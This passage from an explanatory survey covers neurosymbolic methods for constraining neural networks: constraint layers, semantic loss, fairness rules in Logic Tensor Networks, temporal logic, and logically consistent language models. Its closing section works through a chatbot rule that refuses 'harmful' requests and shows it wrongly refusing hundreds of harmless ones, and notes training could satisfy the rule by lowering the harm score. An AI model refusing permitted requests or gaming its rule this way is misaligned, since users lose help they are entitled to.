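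The order in which the layer processes the outputs can change the answer, so choosing the order means deciding in advance which output to trust. Suppose the rule is "cats are animals" and the network outputs 0.8 for "cat" and 0.4 for "animal". If "cat" comes first, the layer can satisfy the rule by raising "animal" to 0.8. If "animal" comes first, the rule becomes "if it is not an animal, it is not a cat", and the layer can lower "cat" to 0.4. With a threshold of one half, the picture is labeled as both a cat and an animal in the first case and as neither in the second.

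*PiShield* (2024) provides layers of this kind as a software package and guarantees that the outputs meet the requirements for any input. *Casper* (2026) proposes a layer based on projection, which generally means moving an output to a nearby permitted one. The layer is meant to guarantee compliance, scale well, and require no engineering for each new problem beyond writing the rules.

These layers can enforce only rules about the outputs for a single input. They can't enforce the rule that the correct digit must keep the highest score, because it depends on the correct label, which the layer doesn't have. Developers still need training and verification for such rules, but they can add a layer to enforce the others.

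### Soft and hard constraints on the same tasks

In October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues compared the semantic loss with semantic probabilistic layers on 18 tasks. They measured consistency, the share of test predictions that obey the correct formula. The table shows six of the tasks, with formulas written by experts. The layer's consistency was 100% on all six.

| Task | Consistency, no rule | Consistency, semantic loss | F1, no rule | F1, semantic loss | F1, layer |
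|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% | 74 | 85 | 79 |
| Kand-Logic (coloured shapes) | 19% | 21% | 72 | 72 | 70 |
| Sushi rankings | 6% | 88% | 16 | 18 | 29 |
| ROAD-R (driving scenes) | 65% | 81% | 27 | 28 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 63% | 70% | 52 | 53 | 35 |
| Paths on a game map | 86% | 91% | 78 | 77 | 87 |

The semantic loss improved consistency on all six tasks shown but never raised it to 100%. Including runs with equivalent formulas from language models, consistency was 23% to 42% on sudoku and 21% to 22% on Kand-Logic. A sudoku network can have an F1 score of 85 and still produce mostly illegal grids, because a single wrong cell makes a grid illegal.

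The layer helped a lot on sushi rankings and game maps, but on CIFAR-100 its F1 score was 17 points lower than the score of the network without a rule. The layer also replaces the usual final part of the classifier, so the rule may not have caused the whole difference.

The wording of the formula also affected the layer. On sudoku, language models given less detailed descriptions wrote formulas that were logically equivalent to the expert's, but the layer's F1 score fell from 79 to between 30 and 56. This is probably because the layer's adjustable parameters belong to the compiled circuit, and equivalent formulas can produce different circuits. With the semantic loss, the same formulas gave scores between 82 and 89.

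### When the formula is wrong

The study tested how well language models can turn written descriptions into formulas for such systems, to support experts rather than replace them. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a formula equivalent to the expert's for 16 of the 18 tasks when given detailed descriptions. With less detailed descriptions, only 22 of the 41 usable formulas from three models were equivalent. One unusable formula for multiplying two digits left out 45 of the 102 variables. It should have set these variables to false because they stood for products that no two digits can have, such as 11 and 13.

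For a variant of Kand-Logic, the smallest of the three models, qwen3-8b, wrote a formula that permitted only 2% of the valid combinations. Training on this formula with the semantic loss lowered consistency with the correct rule from 66% to 42%. Bortolotti and colleagues explain that the labels pushed the network towards valid answers while the formula pushed it away from most of them, and the resulting compromise often satisfied neither.

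With the layer, the same formula kept consistency at 100% because it permitted only valid answers. But it also prevented the network from giving 98% of valid answers, and the F1 score fell from 81 to 70, a problem that measuring consistency alone would not have revealed.

Formulas that permitted too much usually did less harm. On the game maps, two models wrote formulas that allowed 1.75 times as many combinations as the expert's, but the layer's F1 score fell by only one to three points. A network can learn from the labelled examples to avoid combinations that the formula wrongly allows, but the examples can't make a layer produce an answer that the formula forbids.

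The worst result came from a formula for driving scenes that qwen3-8b wrote from a less detailed description. The formula permitted some invalid combinations and excluded some valid ones. The layer made every prediction satisfy this formula, but every prediction broke the correct rule, and the F1 score fell from 31 to 3. With the semantic loss, the same formula gave 38% consistency and an F1 score of 25, because the network could still follow the labels where they contradicted the formula.

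Rules that experts write can also be wrong. A layer that enforced the rule about cushions and armrests would prevent a network from ever identifying a leg as part of a chair, however clear the photograph. A soft constraint would leave that answer possible, so it is safer for a rule that has exceptions.

Enforcement also can't correct concepts that have the wrong meanings, because a reasoning shortcut already satisfies every rule. If a car's network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops when it should, so an enforcement layer would change nothing. A verifier could prove that the car always stops when the "red light" output is high, but the proof would not show that the output detects red lights.

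## Specifying behaviour in fairness, decision-making and language models

If a model's behaviour follows from written rules, a developer should be able to change that behaviour by editing the rules and retraining. Researchers have tried this with decisions about people, game-playing agents and language models.

### Adding a fairness rule to a trained classifier

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI*, worked with networks that predict income, credit risk and reoffending. They used Logic Tensor Networks in a cycle: train on data, query the network, add rules about whatever the queries reveal, and train again. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, describe the credit example in more detail. SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, pointed to unequal treatment of women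 and men. They sorted both sexes into risk classes and added a rule for each class i, roughly

∀x ∈ RFᵢ ∀y ∈ RMᵢ (default(x) ↔ default(y))

RFᵢ contains the women in the class and RMᵢ contains the men. If "for all" is computed as a plain average, the aim is for both groups to have the same predicted default rate.

The risk classes are a weak point because they come from the network's own assessment. If the classes are bands of its raw score, a woman whose score is too high because of her sex will share a band with men who really are riskier than she is. The rule then only requires the network to treat her as it treats those men. Ranking women and men separately and pairing equal ranks would avoid this.

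*Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023) lists the rival methods in these experiments as a naive Bayes classifier and a neural network with fairness constraints in its loss. In *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, Wagner (2022) reports higher accuracy than another constraint-based network while maintaining fairness on two common measures.

Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023), in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, used the same three kinds of prediction and give figures for before and after. Their knowledge base has the usual two label formulas for a classifier C, plus one fairness rule about a privileged and an unprivileged group:

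∀x (Priv(x) → C(x)) ↔ ∀x (Unpriv(x) → C(x))

The groups are men and women for income and credit, and white and black defendants for reoffending. The ratio in the table is one group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other's, so 1 means equal rates.

| Data | Accuracy, no fairness rule | Accuracy, with rule | Ratio before | Ratio with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 80.5% | 82.3% | 0.36 | 0.95 |
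| COMPAS (reoffending) | 63.1% | 64.3% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| German credit | 67.5% | 69.9% | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The rule brought the rates close together on all three data sets, and accuracy rose slightly. Greco and colleagues suggest that the network without the rule was overfitting. The "before" ratios match those in the data sets' own labels, so they probably describe the labels, not the unconstrained network's predictions. The German result is also less impressive than it looks, because about 70% of the applicants are good credit risks, so a program that approved everybody would match the network's accuracy and have a ratio of exactly 1.

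Requiring equal rates of positive predictions also limits accuracy when the groups' labels differ. Judging by the Adult figures, about 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn over $50,000. The network with the rule predicts this for roughly 24% of the men and 22% of the women, so it must be wrong about at least 8% of the men and 11% of the women. These errors are a fault if the developer wants to predict incomes, but may not be if the aim is to share out an opportunity.

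### What the fairness rule means

In classical logic, Greco and colleagues' formula doesn't require the two groups to have equal rates of positive predictions. It is true if everyone in both groups gets a positive prediction, or if at least one person in each group doesn't. A classifier that approved 99% of men and 1% of women would satisfy it.

The formula expresses equal rates only if its quantifiers are calculated in the right way. Greco and colleagues got their best results with the plain average (p = 1), but even then each average has to cover only its own group. Suppose both averages run over the same list of 200 men and 100 women, and the classifier approves half of each group. Everyone outside a group automatically satisfies that group's implication, so the men's side of the formula is 0.67 and the women's is 0.83, although the rates are equal. With a guarded quantifier on each side,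 both would be 0.5.

Greco and colleagues also found that the Gödel R-implication kept accuracy highest, although it was the worst choice in van Krieken and colleagues' test on digits. They explain that group membership is fixed, so training loses nothing if the "if" half gets no gradient. Another reason is the double arrow, which is two implications joined by "and". If both groups have a rate of 0.5, the Reichenbach implication gives 0.75 in each direction, and the product is 0.56. This product rises as both rates move towards 0 or towards 1, so training rewards approving nobody. The Gödel version gives 1 whenever the rates are equal.

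Greco and colleagues present the method as a way to state a fairness requirement without rewriting the loss. They wrote only one formula, but also had to choose an implication, a value of p and a weight for the rule. The weight was about 2.7 for Adult and different for the other data sets. Someone who changes the fairness rule may have to search for all three again.

Many other fairness rules can be used. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* (Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues, 2025) uses Logic Tensor Networks to require that a person would get the same decision if their sex or race had been different. If a woman applies to law school, her sex may also have influenced her grades and test scores, so a second model has to estimate what those would have been if she were a man. It learns this from data and from a diagram, drawn by experts, of which features influence which. The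 paper reports better counterfactual fairness than three recent methods, but how well the rule works depends on how accurate these estimates are.

In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues point out that several definitions of fairness can each be desirable but incompatible with one another. Their system models assumptions about the bias instead. Logic makes it easy to replace one definition with another and compare the results, but it can't determine which definition a bank or a court should use.

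### Telling a network that a quagga is not a zebra

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also edited the behaviour of GoogLeNet, an image classifier that other researchers had trained without rules. The network has no output for "striped", so they trained a probe, a small linear classifier, to detect stripes from the activity in one of the network's inner layers. They trained it on 150 pictures of striped things and 150 of things without stripes. The probe then served as the predicate stripe(x). Other probes detected members of the horse family and black-and-white objects.

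The query "striped members of the horse family are zebras" had a truth value of 0.98. The network accordingly classified a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, as a zebra. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added the rule

∀x (equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬bw(x) → ¬zebra(x))

where bw means black and white. Its truth value rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five iterations of retraining. The network's "zebra" output for the quagga fell to 0.08, while the truth value of "striped member of the horse family" was still 0.97. Training had therefore changed the conclusion instead of satisfying the rule vacuously.

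This is the clearest example of a rule edit changing a specific behaviour, but it involves only one rule, and the paper illustrates the effect with one picture. The paper does not report accuracy on ordinary zebras or the network's other classes after retraining, so the side effects are unknown.

### Rules for agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect what happens next, unlike a classifier's decisions, which are separate. The agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that earns more reward. Badreddine and Spranger (2019), in *Injecting Prior Knowledge for Transfer Learning into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe their work as the first use of Logic Tensor Networks in reinforcement learning.

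Their agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing circles, squares and crosses. In the first scenario it gained a point for each circle and lost one for each cross, and the knowledge base had two rules:

∀x (circle(x) ↔ goto(x))

∀x (cross(x) ↔ avoid(x))

Pretrained detectors recognised the shapes. A Logic Tensor Network learned the predicates "goto" and "avoid" from the rules and produced a map of the grid for each. The agent received these maps along with the picture. Every 50 epochs, or ten million steps, the researchers changed which shapes earned points and edited the rules to match.

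Agents that saw only the picture, or the picture and the detected shapes, had to relearn the game after every change. Agents with the goto and avoid maps learned faster, and their performance dropped less with each successive change. They had learned to rely on the maps, so editing a rule changed their behaviour without a new policy.

The rules here provided extra input to the agent and did not add a loss on its actions, so only the game's own reward penalised it for stepping on an object marked "avoid". The logic is also very simple. Each rule gives a shape a second name, and a lookup table could have produced the same maps. *SymDQN* (2025) is a later attempt to bring symbolic knowledge into a reinforcement-learning agent.

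Rules like these describe a single moment, but many requirements on an agent concern its behaviour over time. For example, a robot must eventually return to its dock, or a car must keep braking until it has stopped. A car that releases the brake before it has stopped breaks the second rule, even though its state at each moment may be acceptable. Temporal logic can express these requirements because it adds the operators "always", "eventually" and "until".

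Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, turn such operators into differentiable functions. Modal logic evaluates statements across several "worlds", which can be moments in time, people's beliefs or other situations. The same two operators can then mean "always" and "eventually", or "obligatory" and "permitted". The system computes "A until B" backwards from the last moment:

(A until B)ₜ = Bₜ or (Aₜ and (A until B)ₜ₊₁)

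For example, the Łukasiewicz operators that Sulc and Naddour use can be applied to "brake until stopped" over three moments. In this example, "stopped" has the values 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and "brake" has the values 0.9 and 0.8 at the first two moments.

1. At the third moment, the rule has the value of "stopped", 0.9.
2. At the second, it is 0.1 + (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.8.
3. At the first, it is 0 + (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.7.

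A low value for "brake" at any moment before the car stops lowers the result, so the gradient reaches every action in the sequence. But the gradient can disappear in long sequences. If "brake" is 0.9 at each of ten moments and the car has certainly stopped at the eleventh, each step subtracts 0.1 and the final value is 0. Adding more moments then leaves the rule with no gradient.

Sulc and Naddour tested "until" on putting shuffled five-sentence stories back in order. Their system got 32.7% of the stories completely right, compared with 21.3% for a network that scored pairs of sentences using the same inputs. In another test, the rules were that an aircraft engine with over 100 cycles of life left must count as safe, and one with under 30 as possibly failing soon. The rules produced a readable safety margin but didn't improve detection. The system ranked a failing engine above a healthy one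 98.0% of the time, compared with 98.8% for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

In neither test does a network choose actions, so these results don't show that editing a temporal rule would change what an agent does.

### How a sentence becomes a probability

Language models need a different kind of predicate, because their inputs and outputs are text. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) treats each sentence as a yes-or-no variable. The probability of "an albatross is a bird" is the probability that the model's next word is "yes" when it is given the question "Is an albatross a bird?". Any formula over such variables then has a semantic loss.

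Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.4 to "a daffodil is mortal", and the rule is that the first implies the second. The rule's probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. Training on the rule would raise the probability of the second statement but also lower that of the first, which is known to be true. Calanzone and colleagues therefore add the known fact to the formula, making it "a daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower it is mortal". This formula's probability is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the gradient now raises the probabilities of both statements.

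The training and test data came from BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules. The training set has 1,072 facts about seven subjects, and the test set has 12,636 facts about 85. The first experiment used Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score on facts, followed by how often the model answered "true" to a rule's conclusion when it also answered "true" to the rule's condition.

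| Training facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only facts that appear in the rules' conditions | 0.03 / 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| 5% of all facts | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
| 75% | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.98 |

Without any further training, Macaw scored 0.81 and 0.83. ConCoRD, which corrects the model's answers with a logic solver without changing the model, scored 0.91 on both. The semantic loss helped most when the model was trained on few facts, and its advantage was gone once the model was trained on 75% of them. The first row exaggerates the gap, because about 90% of the facts are false and the ordinary model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. Balancing true and false examples would have made the comparison fairer.

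### Consistent about one rule, inconsistent about another

A second experiment used Llama 2, a general language model, and varied the rules. In the table, "Implication" is how often the model accepted a rule's conclusion when the rule's condition was known to be true. "Negation" is how often it gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

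| Model and training | Facts (F1) | Implication | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52 |
| Labelled facts only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 117 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 62 |
| Implication rules | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 67 |
| Both kinds of rule | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 62 |
| 70 billion parameters, untrained | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 45 |

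("Untrained" here means without training on BeliefBank.)

The model trained on implications got nearly every fact right, but in 99% of cases it gave a statement and its negation the same answer. For example, it would label both "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" as true. The implications contained no negated sentences, so the loss did not penalise this. Adding the negation rule fixed most of the problem but lowered the model's score on facts by 23 points.

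A language model trained on logical rules may need to be given every rule that people take for granted, such as that accepting a statement means rejecting its opposite. Calanzone and colleagues recommend training on all the rules that matter for the task. They also write that training on negation alone improved factual accuracy by 19%, but their table shows a fall of that size, from 0.27 to 0.22. Perplexity also rose, though much less than with ordinary fine-tuning.

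In a test of transfer, the model was trained on the properties of six categories, including "dog" and "car", and then asked about 432 narrower ones. Its F1 score on facts was 0.72, compared with 0.21 for the original model and 0.47 for the original model with two examples in its prompt. Negation consistency rose from 0.26 to 0.42, but consistency on reversed rules ("not B, so not A") fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

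Training on BeliefBank's implications also made the model's answers more consistent on EntailmentBank, a set of 302 chains of scientific reasoning that it had not trained on. However, every statement in those chains is true, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would be perfectly consistent.

All this evidence concerns short factual questions and models that were already old in 2025. The rules make a model's yes-or-no answers agree with one another, but they don't ensure that an essay or a long conversation will agree with those answers. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) discusses semantic constraints as a way to evaluate language models.

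### Predicates without definitions

A developer of a chatbot might want to write

∀x (harmful(x) → refuse(x))

where x ranges over users' requests. The formula takes a few seconds to write, but "harmful" has no definition that a computer can evaluate. Someone has to train a network to recognise harmful requests, and the examples for that network decide most of what the chatbot will do.

Suppose the network recognises 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and 1% of requests are harmful. If the chatbot follows the rule perfectly, out of 10,000 requests it refuses 90 harmful ones, answers the other ten harmful ones, and refuses 495 harmless ones. The rule holds every time when measured with the network's own outputs. Training both predicates together could be worse, because the system can satisfy the rule by lowering the network's score for "harmful". Freezing the network,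 as Greco and colleagues in effect did by reading group membership from the data, prevents this but keeps its mistakes.

The successful examples used much easier predicates. Sex is a column in the credit data, remaining engine life is a number of cycles, and a few hundred pictures were enough to learn stripes. *Ethical AI through Neurosymbolic Methods* describes it as an advantage that its architectures don't depend on a particular definition of fairness or harm. This independence lets an organisation change its definition without rebuilding the system, but the organisation still has to supply one.

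A developer can break "harmful" into smaller predicates, such as "asks how to make a weapon" and "includes working instructions". People may agree on these more easily and can test each one separately. But the rules then need exceptions for novelists, historians and safety engineers, and each exception adds another predicate to train.

If the predicates have exact definitions, training may be unnecessary. For example, ordinary code can block every payment that exceeds a limit and lacks a recorded approval. Training on rules is most useful when a definition is exact but the system can't evaluate it when it must decide, as with remaining engine life, or when a rule concerns many decisions together, such as a requirement for equal approval rates.

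### Logic or prose

Developers of large language models mostly specify behaviour in prose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents, and each company uses its own in training. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority, and illustrates its principles with sample exchanges. Anthropic's constitution mostly explains its reasoning and relies on the model's judgement, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions.

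Wagner and d'Avila Garcez argue that natural language is too informal and ambiguous for specifying how a model should behave. A logical formula has a fixed structure, so a user can query the model with it, get a number, change the formula and measure the difference. They want this to happen in stages throughout training, and object to correcting a model only after it has learned from huge amounts of uncurated data. They also call the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, unethical, partly because it exposes workers to hate speech and descriptions of abuse for hours a day. This exposure is a weak reason to prefer logic, since a network trained to recognise "harmful" content has to learn from the same material.

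Prose can express more than a logical formula. It can state the purpose of a rule, and a model trained on a wide range of text can apply that purpose to a case nobody foresaw. A formula covers only the cases that its predicates distinguish. However, two readers may disagree about whether a reply complies with a paragraph, while anyone who accepts the predicates' values will compute the same result for a formula. A solver can also search a set of true-or-false rules for contradictions, which is much harder to do reliably for a long prose document.

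Calanzone and colleagues' method suggests a way to combine prose definitions with logical formulas. A developer could ask a language model "Is this request harmful?", with a definition of harm in the prompt, and use the probability of "yes" as the predicate in a formula. Training the model to satisfy the formula would then make its refusals consistent with its own judgements of harm. Those judgements would still depend on the definition and its exact wording, since Calanzone and colleagues had to train on several prompt formats to make their models less sensitive to phrasing.

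Revising a specification written in logic is more like revising one written in prose than advocates of logic suggest. Whether a developer edits a formula or a paragraph, the change usually affects the model only through more training, which can also alter other behaviour. With a formula, the developer can easily measure the intended change, but will detect an unintended one only if somebody has written a query for it. For example, a developer who had measured only facts and implications would have missed that Llama 2 had stopped distinguishing statements from their negations.
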